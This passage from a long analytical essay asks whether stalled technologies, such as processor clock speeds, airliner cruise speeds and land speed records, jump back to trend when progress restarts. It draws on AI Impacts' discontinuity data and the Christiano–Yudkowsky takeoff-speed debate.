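Even 2% a year may overstate the growth, because recent top speeds are short boosts on one or a few cores, while the Pentium 4 routinely ran its only core at 3.8 GHz. In the same leak, Nova Lake's main cores have base speeds of 2.0 to 3.6 GHz, which is the rate they normally sustain within the rated power. By that measure clock speed has fallen since 2004, although each chip now has many more cores sharing the power.

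The old trend is a poor target for a recovery. If clock speed had kept growing at 32% a year, it would have reached about 1,700 GHz by 2026. Light travels less than a fifth of a millimetre during one cycle at that speed, so a signal could not cross a processor core even in several cycles. Growth would therefore have slowed a great deal even if voltage had kept falling.

### Physical limit or design choice?

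One explanation is that clock speeds stalled because of a power limit, and engineers turned to multiple cores in response. If so, they left little unused capacity behind, and clock speed is not really a neglected metric. The other explanation gives more weight to designers' choices. Danowitz and colleagues found that transistors kept switching faster after 2000, but designers gave up very deep pipelines and made each stage do more work. Processors with shorter pipelines then took years to match the clock speeds of the older designs. Deep pipelines were still possible, and might even have given the highest performance, but they used too much energy.

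Returning to deeper pipelines would therefore raise advertised clock speeds, but it would also increase power use. Higher clock speeds usually need higher voltages, and if voltage has to rise in proportion to clock speed, power rises with the cube of clock speed. Doubling the permitted power would then raise clock speed by only 26%, less than a year's progress before 2004. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a small gain in the speed of their 90-nanometre circuit took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

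AMD's FX-9590 shows the effect in a commercial product. It was a faster version of the FX-8350, made with the same process. AMD raised the base clock from 4.0 to 4.7 GHz and the rated power from 125 to 220 watts. A 17.5% faster clock therefore came with 76% more rated power, compared with the 62% increase that the cube rule predicts.

Overclockers, who run processors beyond their rated speed, have gone much further. A Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx set the current record of 9,206 MHz with an Intel Core i9-14900KF, according to heise online's *Record clock speed*. Only one core reached that speed, and only briefly. Overclockers choose such chips from dozens or sometimes hundreds, and this one had to be cooled with liquid helium. The first record above 9 GHz was 9,008.82 MHz, according to HWCooling's *Breakthrough overclocking record*, so later attempts have added only 2.2%. Plaisier (2024),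 a member of the team that passed 9.1 GHz, also lists an exceptional processor and liquid helium among the requirements for a record.

PC Gamer's *Asus breaks the overclocking world record with 9.044GHz Intel 14900KF CPU* lists a 1,200-watt power supply for one of these machines, but this doesn't measure how much power the processor used. The i9-14900KF normally boosts to 6.0 GHz, so by the cube rule, running it at 9.2 GHz would take roughly 3.6 times the power. Cooling it would take much more. HWCooling gives the chip's temperature at the first 9 GHz record as −250.2 °C. Because of the Carnot limit, even a perfect refrigerator would need about 12 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room. Real refrigerators are far less efficient, but even with a perfect one, the chip and refrigerator together would use roughly 47 times the chip's original power for a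 53% faster clock.

The records also depend on cooling, which lowers T in kT/q, the quantity that stopped voltage from falling. Cooled transistors leak much less and can tolerate settings that would overheat them at room temperature. The records show that silicon can switch faster than it does in chips on sale, but not that manufacturers are holding back speed they could sell at a reasonable cost. American carmakers were in a much better position in 1981, when they could have returned to 1975 horsepower with cars that still used less fuel than the 1975 models.

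The evidence mostly supports the power-limit explanation. The move to shorter pipelines explains part of the flat stretch in clock speeds after 2004, but designers made that move because deep pipelines used too much energy. Any unused capacity for higher clock speeds that remains is small, and using it would take a lot of energy.

### Faster programs at the same clock speed

The speed of a single core depends on its clock speed, which is the number of cycles it runs each second, and on how many instructions it completes in each cycle. The Pentium 4's successors completed more instructions per cycle. According to doc.surf, a 3.0 GHz Core 2 Duo did much more work per cycle than a single-core 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, and had a maximum rated power of 65 watts for its two cores, compared with the Pentium 4's 84 watts. Some of the power saving came from newer manufacturing, since the Core 2 Duo had 65-nanometre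 transistors and that Pentium 4 had 90-nanometre ones.

Danowitz and colleagues also found that from 2005 to 2011, each new generation of designs across manufacturers raised single-core scores on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of test programs. The gains remained after they adjusted for clock speed and cache, the fast memory on the chip. They attributed them to changes such as extra execution units, which let a core work on more instructions at once, and on-chip memory controllers.

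The raw scores overstate the progress in hardware. Scores on one test program, Libquantum, rose 18-fold on the same hardware because of better compilers, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. Many of the supposedly single-core tests also allowed the compiler to spread work over several cores. These problems make the size of the improvement uncertain, but clock speeds were nearly flat, so it is still true that a core could get faster without a faster clock.

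HotHardware reports that Intel's Nova Lake processors will support an extension that doubles the number of general-purpose registers, the small stores that hold the values a core is using. Programs will need to be recompiled to benefit.

### What could restart clock speed

Better manufacturing can still produce modest gains. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes AMD's chips, plans to begin volume production of a high-frequency process, N2X, in 2027. Hardwareluxx's *Zen 6 mit TSMC N2X* puts its potential speed gain at about 10% over N2P, another process in TSMC's 2-nanometre family. A gain of that size would take about five years at the recent rate, but would have taken only four months at the rate before 2004. A rumour that AMD will use N2X to pass 6 GHz remains unconfirmed.

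A sustained rise in clock speeds would need a transistor that turns off more sharply. If leakage changed tenfold with every 40 millivolts instead of every 80, designers could halve both the threshold and the supply voltage without increasing leakage. Switching energy would fall by three quarters, and the same power could support four times the clock speed, provided the circuits could switch that fast at the lower voltage. This gain would come from a new device, not from capacity built up during the stall. Researchers have made transistors in which electrons tunnel through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it. These can turn off more sharply at room temperature, but they have generally carried too little current for fast processors.

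## Why have airliners not become faster?

Today's long-haul airliners cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 747 did in 1970. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. At cruising altitude, sound travels at about 660 mph, so Mach 0.85 is about 560 mph.

| Entered service | Airliner | Typical cruise speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | de Havilland Comet | about Mach 0.7 |
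| 1958 | Boeing 707 | about Mach 0.82 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | about Mach 0.85 |
| 1976 | Concorde | about Mach 2 |
| 1988 | Airbus A320 | Mach 0.78 |
| 1995 | Boeing 777 | Mach 0.84 |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | Mach 0.85 |
| 2015 | Airbus A350 | Mach 0.85 |

Apart from Concorde, almost all of the gain in airliner speed came in the first few years of jet travel, and the short-haul A320 is slower than the 707. The British-French Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, though only 14 entered airline service. According to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), Concorde flew from New York to London in just under three and a half hours in 1977, and the same trip now takes about seven. Airlines stopped offering a speed they had already sold to passengers, whereas processor makers have never sold a chip that runs at twice today's clock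 speeds.

### What it costs to fly near the speed of sound

Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so some of it passes the speed of sound while the aircraft itself is still slower. These pockets of supersonic air end in shock waves, which waste energy and can make the flow break away from the wing. Both effects add drag. The critical Mach number, M_crit, is the flight speed at which the first supersonic pocket appears. A rule of thumb from early-stage aircraft design gives the extra drag just above it:

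extra drag coefficient ≈ 20(M − M_crit)⁴

If an aircraft's critical Mach number is 0.75 and its drag coefficient without shock waves is 0.025, shock waves add 0.5% to drag at Mach 0.80, 8% at Mach 0.85 and about 40% at Mach 0.90. Designers can delay this rise by sweeping the wings back, making them thinner and keeping the aircraft's total cross-section changing smoothly from nose to tail. But thin, swept wings are heavier for the same strength, and the need for a smoothly changing cross-section restricts the cabin's shape.

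The Breguet range equation shows what extra drag does to an airline's costs:

R = (H/g) × η × (L/D) × ln(W₁/W₂)

R is the distance flown, H is the energy in a kilogram of fuel and g is the acceleration due to gravity. η is the engines' overall efficiency, the share of that energy that pushes the aircraft forward. L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, which differ by the weight of the fuel burned. For jet fuel, H/g is about 4,400 km.

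Speed does not appear in this version, so flying faster affects range only through efficiency and drag. Engineers often replace (H/g) × η with V/c, where V is speed and c is the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust. Treating c as constant overstates the benefit of speed, because jet engines need more fuel per unit of thrust as speed rises. With a constant c, an aircraft could fly 15% faster and lose 13% of its lift-to-drag ratio without losing range. Because c rises in practice, the ratio can fall by less than that before range drops.

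Concorde's engines were roughly 40% efficient at Mach 2, compared with about 35% for those of a typical subsonic airliner. But its lift-to-drag ratio was only about 7.4, compared with about 18 for the subsonic airliner. The equation implies that on a 6,000 km flight, Concorde had to burn about 37% of its starting weight as fuel and the subsonic airliner about 20%. These figures leave out the climb and reserves, but they show that Concorde needed more fuel because of drag, not because its engines were inefficient.

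### The Sonic Cruiser

In 2001 Boeing tried to sell a more modest increase in speed. According to Stanford University's *The Sonic Cruiser*, on 29 March it cancelled the 747X, an enlarged 747, and presented the Sonic Cruiser, a long-range airliner meant to fly just below the speed of sound. At the Paris Air Show in June, Boeing (2001) advertised a speed of Mach 0.98 or more, a range of at least 9,000 nautical miles and flights about 20% shorter. Cruising at Mach 0.98 takes 18% less time than at Mach 0.80, the speed of Boeing's 767, but only 13% less than at Mach 0.85.

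Boeing had considered higher speeds and rejected them. About a year after news of the project leaked, Warwick quoted the project's marketing chief, John Roundhill, on the reasons in *Flight International*. Mach 1.02 would have saved little extra time but needed a bigger engine, because the increase in drag was "dramatic". At Mach 1.2 or 1.6, the aircraft would have burned much more fuel, and with two engines it could not have reached the range Boeing wanted. Even Mach 0.98 required more than simple modifications to the 777's engines.

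Airline executives initially preferred the Sonic Cruiser when Boeing asked them to choose between it and the 747X, according to Stanford University. They were choosing between a faster aircraft and a bigger one, so their preference did not show how much extra fuel airlines would buy to save time. Emirates doubted that it needed the speed. A Boeing executive described the fuel penalty as small, while Airbus put it at 40%. On a 12,000 km flight, with both aircraft weighing the same on landing, Airbus's figure would mean that the Sonic Cruiser's engine efficiency multiplied by its lift-to-drag ratio was about 23% lower. A loss that large is possible near Mach 1, but Airbus was selling a competing aircraft, and neither company could measure the Sonic Cruiser's fuel use because none had been built.

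Boeing hoped that airlines would recover the extra cost by flying each aircraft more. Walt Gillette, who ran the programme, told Warwick that 15% more speed could mean 20% to 30% more use each year. Critics answered that airport slots and night curfews would reduce the gain. Flying faster does not shorten the time an aircraft spends on the ground between flights, so use could rise by more than 15% only if the time saved was enough to fit another flight into the schedule. According to HeraldNet's *Boeing boasts of Sonic Cruiser’s speed, efficiency*, Gillette also said Boeing was trying to avoid any need for higher fares, so the business case relied heavily on flying each aircraft more.

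After the attacks of 11 September 2001, air travel fell sharply, and airlines lost more than $24 billion over 2001 and 2002. Boeing (2002) was still reporting technical progress on the Sonic Cruiser in July 2002, but it dropped the project that December. Airlines now wanted lower running costs more than speed. Boeing instead offered them a conventional airliner, the 7E7, later renamed the 787, which would fly at Mach 0.85 and use about 20% less fuel than comparable aircraft.

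Much of the Sonic Cruiser's technology carried over to the 787. Boeing had planned to use composites for the Sonic Cruiser's wings, tail and much of its fuselage, along with more electrical systems, and General Electric had begun studying an engine for it called "Gen X". Composites make up about half of the 787's weight, compared with around 11% of the 777's, and General Electric's engine for the 787 is the GEnx. The 787 also drew on a conventional, more fuel-efficient design for Mach 0.80 to 0.82 that Boeing had been studying in parallel.

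By 2002, then, lighter structures and better engines could have made airliners faster or cut their fuel use, and airlines chose lower fuel use. American car buyers had faced a similar choice after 1987 and mostly chose power and weight over fuel economy. The Sonic Cruiser is an imperfect test, however. It existed only on paper and in wind tunnels, and Aviation Strategy's *Seattle's sonic tonic* (2001) treated the announcement largely as cover for Boeing's retreat from very large aircraft. Airlines were also in a deep crisis when they turned it down. But they have had profitable years since then, and neither Boeing nor Airbus has launched a Mach 0.98 airliner.

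### Price, demand and the ban on sonic booms

Boeing's proposed Sonic Cruiser would have flown at Mach 0.98, which was legal because the United States bans civil flight over land only above Mach 1. The ban therefore cannot explain why airliners stayed at Mach 0.85. Drag made the extra speed expensive, and too few airlines wanted it at that price.

Above Mach 1, noise becomes a third obstacle. A supersonic aircraft's shock waves reach the ground as a sonic boom, which people can hear along the whole supersonic part of the route. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, tested public reactions to booms in the 1960s and 1970s and provoked a strong backlash. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency banned civil supersonic flight over land in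 1973.

The ban on supersonic flight over the United States closed coast-to-coast routes to Concorde and any successor. Manufacturers could therefore expect to sell fewer aircraft and would have to recover more of their development costs from each one. But Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after arguments over its cost and noise. Concorde also attracted few buyers for ocean routes, where supersonic flight stayed legal.

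Companies could ask the FAA for special authorisation to make supersonic test flights, but it has issued only four: to Scaled Composites in 2003, Gulfstream in 2010, Boom Supersonic in 2024 and Hermeus in 2026. The low number could mean that few companies wanted to build supersonic aircraft, or that the ban put them off trying.

### The revival since 2025

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2025 directing the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December of that year, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline. The proposal would replace the ban with a noise limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot of sonic boom pressure on the ground. Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot.

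The FAA expects the first operators to meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising altitude, which bends a descending shock wave back upwards. If the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, the shock wave turns before it reaches the ground. In still air at average temperatures, sound is about 15% faster at ground level, so the technique works up to about Mach 1.15. Wind and temperature change this maximum speed, so the crew has to adjust speed and altitude. An airliner could therefore cross the United States about a third faster than today, but at speeds where Boeing found that drag and fuel use rose sharply.

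The Colorado company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique on 10 February 2025 with the XB-1, a small test aircraft that had first broken the sound barrier two weeks earlier. NASA is trying to make the boom itself quieter. The shape of its X-59 research aircraft keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump. The X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025 and passed Mach 1 in June 2026, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight*. Within days it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude NASA plans to use over towns. El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026) reports that it had reached Mach 1.53 by September.

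These flights have tested the X-59's speed and handling but not yet its noise. Booms from the F-15 jet that accompanied the first supersonic flight drowned out any sound from the X-59. In late October, NASA still had to measure the thump before flying over communities to ask residents about it. The proposed FAA rule would prohibit even a soft thump above 0.11 pounds per square foot. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, does not expect to finish a standard for quiet booms until 2031.

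The FAA needs a separate rule for noise at take-off and landing, and expects no applications to certify a supersonic airliner until that rule is in place. It planned to propose the rule later in 2026 and finish both rules by mid-2027, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). A bill in Congress would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights whose booms don't reach the ground. In July 2026 the bill was awaiting action in the Senate, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

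### What Boom has had to develop afresh

Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, about 16% slower than Concorde. According to New Atlas, the company has 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American Airlines and Japan Airlines. But Boom had no suitable engine for Overture. The XB-1 flew on secondhand military engines. Rolls-Royce, Boom's original engine partner, left in 2022, and General Electric, Safran and Pratt & Whitney were not interested. Boom then decided to build its own engine.

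Copying Concorde's engine would not have worked because it was too loud. Concorde took off using afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust and are extremely noisy. A 1978 FAA rule exempted Concordes that had flown before 1980 from its airport noise limits, but since 2008 the agency's policy has been that new supersonic airliners should meet the same limits as subsonic ones. Boom therefore needs an engine that is both efficient at Mach 1.7 and quiet at airports. Concorde proved that supersonic airline service was possible, but manufacturers could not bring it back by building the same aircraft again.

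On 21 November 2026 Boom first ran the core of its engine, the central section that compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives a turbine with the hot gas. The run was deliberately short and succeeded on the second attempt. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, had put the chance of success below 50%. The company expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027, and will then have to certify both the engine and the airliner. Boom Supersonic (2026) announced in October that it is also building a factory and developing a foundry to cast its own turbine blades.

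Boom hopes to pay for Overture by selling a version of its engine as a power generator for AI data centres. Crusoe, a data-centre company, ordered 29 generators for $1.25 billion, but the deal collapsed in September 2026. Boom's official target for Overture was 2029. In October United's chief executive said the airliner would take longer, and Scholl conceded that it might come a year or two later than Boom had hoped. Even if everything now goes well, it will therefore probably arrive nearly 30 years after Concorde's retirement.

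### Was regulation the main obstacle?

Airliners show that a neglected metric can go unimproved for fifty years even when improvement is technically possible. Every increase in speed would have required more fuel, and airlines kept using better technology to save fuel instead. Unlike American carmakers in 1981, aircraft designers had no easy way to return to the old performance.

Supporters of the new rules blame the government much more. When the FAA announced its proposal, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said outdated rules had held back engineers and manufacturers. They have a good argument. A ban on speed gave manufacturers no reward for making a quieter supersonic aircraft, since even a silent one would have been illegal over land. Without the most valuable American routes, investors had little reason to pay for the engines and airframes that might have brought the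 price down. So present costs could be partly a result of the ban.

The next few years should help settle the disagreement. The FAA knows of two manufacturers developing supersonic passenger aircraft, and assumes in its cost estimate that five operators will seek approval within five years. If the ban was the main obstacle, established engine makers should return to supersonic projects once the rules are final, and airlines should turn pre-orders into firm purchases before Overture is proven. If the cost of speed was the main obstacle, Boom will probably still have to build its engine alone after mid-2027, and Boeing and Airbus will keep designing their next airliners for about Mach 0.8. A delay to Overture alone would be weak evidence for either explanation, because a new company building its first airliner and first engine could easily be late even in a strong market.

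## How often have stalled technologies jumped when progress restarted?

None of the three technologies described so far has jumped. AI Impacts has looked for jumps in many more technologies. In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger published a search for technologies that caught up quickly after an interruption, and concluded that there were no good examples. An earlier project, which Katja Grace described in 2020, collected sudden jumps whether or not a stall came first.

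### Heninger's search

Heninger used two data collections. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own collection has 21 case studies of suspected jumps, most of which follow the best performance achieved over time. Together they supplied several hundred graphs. He looked for steady growth along a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth that brought the metric back to its old trend line.

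When he found that shape, he looked into the causes. A case counted only if the pause was exogenous and better inputs, such as engines for cars or steel for bridges, had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

Heninger found only one case in which growth sped up after an exogenous pause, and even that one didn't return to its old trend. Many of the graphs had no clear trend to return to, and in many others growth after the pause was no faster than before. Sudden jumps were more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause.

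### The land speed record

The one case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Drivers set a new record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose rapidly for two years, then stalled again just short of the trend line from 1920 to 1940. AI Impacts puts growth at 1.8 mph a year shortly before the jet cars and 164 mph a year afterwards.

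Engines kept improving while the record stood still. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. The potential for faster cars therefore grew, although the war accounts for only six years of the 24-year stall. Money was also scarce. Even the most expensive record cars have cost no more than tens of millions of dollars, and Heninger suggests that somebody might have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

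A count of single jumps can miss a surge like this one, in which a metric recovers through a quick series of smaller steps. When AI Impacts compared each new record with a straight-line trend through all the earlier ones, none was ten years ahead of that trend, because the jet cars' records came so close together. Splitting the history into several trends produces four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years.

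### Pauses with technical causes

The graph for optical fibre came closest to the pattern Heninger was looking for. The metric is the data a fibre carries per second multiplied by the distance it can carry it. This grew steadily, paused, then rose quickly to its old trend line and followed it for at least another decade. But Heninger excluded it because the pause had a technical cause. Most new generations of fibre needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Engineers were still working on the metric during the pause, but they could not achieve this gain until they had solved all three problems.

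Particle accelerators show a similar pattern. The record collision energy followed three S-shaped curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each design brought fast growth, then diminishing returns, until physicists invented another. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either fibre or accelerators.

Excluding technical pauses makes sense for a question about halting AI by law, but Heninger's two categories do not cover neglected metrics, because no war or law has stopped engineers who turn from one metric to another, and they have not necessarily met a technical barrier. He would still have noticed a neglected metric that returned sharply to trend, since he checked the shape of each graph before its cause. However, most entries in the Performance Curve Database track cost and output, which manufacturers rarely stop caring about, so it probably contains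 few neglected metrics. American horsepower would not have matched the shape he was looking for, because it recovered gradually and has no consistent record from before the slump.

A reader of AI Impacts' post suggested another reason why jumps after pauses are rare. Most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, so when that research stops, little progress builds up elsewhere to catch up on. A jump is more plausible when progress depends mainly on an input that other industries keep improving, as land speed records depended on jet engines.

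### Bans and heavy regulation

Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, provides only weak evidence about whether costs drop sharply when production resumes. Industrial methods improved a great deal during the ban, and distillers and brewers abroad kept working, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after the ban, so he used consumption instead. It was lower after Prohibition than before, which he took as a sign that costs had not fallen sharply. But Prohibition ended during the Great Depression, when many people had less to spend, and drinking habits may have changed during 13 years of illegality.

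His other example, nuclear power, relies on predictions because governments have not lifted the restrictions. American nuclear plants became cheaper to build in the 1960s, then costs rose dramatically as safety regulation increased. Supporters argue that lighter regulation could cut costs tenfold, to their 1960s level, but they don't predict that costs would fall to where the earlier trend would have taken them by now.

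Those two predictions are very far apart. Heninger fitted a trend line to nuclear plant costs from 1963 to 1966 and extended it. The line falls by a factor of 100 between 2000 and 2023, or about tenfold every 11.5 years, so it falls by a factor of about 100,000 from 1966 to 2023. If present costs are ten times those of the 1960s, returning to the trend would make nuclear plants about a million times cheaper. Heninger accepts that the trend would probably not have lasted, and four years of data are a poor basis for forecasting nearly sixty years ahead. The example mainly shows that a full return to trend can become absurd after a long stall.

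Television is another possible case. A reader commenting on the 2021 *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* surveyed the histories of 50 technologies and judged that 12 had plausibly made a big jump at some point. The reader listed television only as a "maybe", noting that a ban stopped work on it during the Second World War and that it "picked up faster afterwards". This is the pattern Heninger was looking for, but the reader gave no measurements.

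The same reader first attributed Europe's sudden progress in printing to unused capacity from China, where printers worked with a much harder script. Another commenter objected that European printers had almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones. Gutenberg's method of casting type in quantity had no Chinese precedent, and Europe also had cheap paper from water-powered mills. The reader then marked this explanation as probably wrong.

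### Jumps of every kind

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) covers 37 technological trends (38 in the accompanying data). Ten events clearly broke with the earlier trend and each brought more than a century of progress at once. Five more clear breaks each brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 events also brought at least ten years of progress at once, but the earlier trend was too uncertain for Grace to call them clear breaks.

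The ten largest clear jumps are listed below. The fourth column gives the time since the previous record in the study's data.

| Year | Event | Metric | Years since previous record | Increase | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | 1,350 | 4.8x | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 3 | 6x | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2 | 32x | about 2,100 |
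| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 8 | 78x | about 1,300 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 4 | 2.5x | about 230 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 10 | 4.1x | about 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | 2 | 1.9x | about 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | 3 | 2,400x | about 7,000 |
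| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 12 | 35x | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest superconductor | 1 | 2.7x | 140 |

Nine of the ten large jumps came within 12 years of the previous record, so such jumps do not usually follow long stalls. But a metric can have set a record recently and still have been improving very slowly. Before nuclear weapons, explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight.

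About a third of the trends had at least one of these large, clear jumps. That is an upper bound, because the team chose trends it already suspected of jumping.

### How many jumps followed a stall?

The full dataset lists 88 jumps of ten years or more, counting an event once for each metric in which it caused a jump. Of these, 18 came more than 20 years after the previous data point. Five of the 18 concern book production, which the team measured only every 50 or 100 years, so those gaps can't show whether progress had stalled. The other 13 come from seven events: a Tibetan bridge, the V-2 rocket, two pyramids, a church, the Washington Monument and the Burj Khalifa. Only the Pyramid of Djoser counted as a clear break after such a gap.

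The team also labelled 28 of the 88 jumps according to whether they followed progress or stagnation. It chose stagnation for only three, all of them Columbus's second voyage under different metrics. He averaged 5.8 knots across the Atlantic in 1493, up from 3.3 knots the year before. This counts as a jump of 1,465 years because the only crossing in the data before 1492 is from about the year 1000. The team noted that nobody had been trying to go faster.

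These counts probably understate how often stalled metrics jump. Grace called a jump clear only if it broke with a well-established trend, and a long stall makes the trend uncertain. Her team did not treat either the Washington Monument or the Burj Khalifa's record among freestanding structures as an obvious jump, partly because of the lack of recent progress. As explained earlier, subtracting the length of the stall also means that a full return to the old trend counts as zero.

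The same method can exaggerate small gains. The Washington Monument was about nine metres taller than the previous record, set in 1311. But the team's trend line began in 10,000 BC and rose by about 1.4 centimetres a year, so nine metres equalled 679 years of progress. Subtracting the 573 years that had passed left the monument 106 years ahead of the trend, so it counted as a large discontinuity.

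The Burj Khalifa is a better example of a stalled record overtaking its old trend. The record for the tallest freestanding structure had stood at 553 metres since 1975, when builders completed the main structure of Toronto's CN Tower. The Burj Khalifa raised it to 830 metres in 2009. The record had grown by an average of about 4.2 metres a year from 1884 to 1975, so the 277-metre increase equalled 66 years of progress after a 34-year stall. The stall was partly a result of tracking only the record. Skyscrapers had kept getting taller, from 452 metres in 1998 to 509 in 2004, but none had passed the CN Tower, a communications tower.

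Jumps also tended to begin a period of faster growth. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. A metric that was only catching up to its old trend should return to its old growth rate afterwards, so faster growth points to a new technology instead.

The brightness of artificial light had grown by about half a percent a year, but after the argon flash of 1943 and then the laser, it grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. The long stall ended because researchers found another way to make light. Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the project, noted in an essay for AI Impacts that nobody would have needed the argon flash if they could have made arc lamps brighter.

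### Capacity that builds up outside the record

The first non-stop transatlantic flight may be a better example of stored capacity than any Heninger discusses. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the crossing but suspended it during the First World War. Aircraft improved during the war, and several teams prepared to fly when peace returned. The record for crossing speed jumped in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

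But the war was probably not necessary for the jump. As Grace explains, aircraft could not affect the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of 30 mph, about the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Aircraft then became faster every year, but the record showed none of this progress until they had enough range to cross, when it showed all of it at once.

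Ballistic missiles crossed a similar threshold. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to be far faster than aircraft. Grace points out that people following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. Latent capacity can therefore build up without a stall if one part of a technology improves while another part keeps the technology from being used.

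### Do neglected metrics jump more often?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that stalled technologies do jump when progress restarts. When many people are trying to improve a metric, they find the easy improvements early, and later progress comes in small steps. When few people are trying, large improvements can stay unused until somebody wants them. In a passage that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, Christiano wrote that features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time".

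Humans are far better than chimpanzees at science and engineering, although the two species are closely related, and some people take this as a sign that AI could make a similar leap. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for being useful in this way. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to improve more smoothly.

Grace's data seem at first sight to fit the argument. Her team separated features of a technology, such as a ship's size, from measures close to its purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day.

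| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Main performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

Product features had about 14 times as many jumps per trend as the main performance of products. But building heights and ship sizes account for 46 of the 73 jumps in features, and several buildings count three or four times under slightly different definitions of height. The share of trends with any jump is less sensitive to this repetition, and it differs less, at 81% for features and 33% for main performance. The 33% comes from only six trends.

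Being a feature is also only a rough sign of neglect. Grace left open whether jumps are rarer where people put more effort into a metric. Her team guessed at the effort behind 15 of the jumps, all in transatlantic speed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The five clear breaks all scored 3 or 4, while the five jumps that scored 1 or 2 were all unclear. The neglect argument predicts the opposite. But 15 guesses are very few, and the team did not score periods without jumps, so the data cannot show whether neglect makes a jump more likely.

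Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance more abruptly, rejected the argument. In his exchange with Christiano, he said that the different conditions in evolution do not show that progress will be smooth when people aim at usefulness. He argued that a small technical change can have a large effect once it passes a threshold. His example was AlphaGo, which contained little new technology compared with earlier AI but broke the trend in computer Go. Nuclear weapons are also a problem for a simple version of the neglect argument, because the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and still produced one of the largest jumps in Grace's data.

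People also disagree about what counts as neglect. In a discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano linked the small number of people working on early aircraft to how far those aircraft were from being useful. He said that as aircraft became more useful, aviation would grow into an industry and progress would become steadier. A critic replied that it is easy to redraw the boundaries of a field afterwards. Few people were working on powered aircraft in 1903, but many were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Unless somebody defines the field before the jump, people can attribute almost any surprise to neglect.

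The argument is more convincing for individual cases where people could already have improved a metric. Korzekwa believes many jumps in ship size and building height happened because somebody wanted a bigger ship or a taller building, and suitable materials and methods were already available. The Paris Gun may be similar. Germany used it to frighten Parisians from about 75 miles away, and its shells reached an altitude of 42 km, up from a previous record of 17 km. It fired a small payload, was only accurate enough to hit a city and needed frequent new barrels. Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

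Those jumps were expensive, and few people wanted to repeat them. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun's altitude record lasted until the V-2 rocket of 1942. Concorde, also in the data, was a 19-year jump in transatlantic passenger speed after 15 years without a new record. Airlines later went back to slower aircraft.

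## What decides how fast a neglected capability can be rebuilt?

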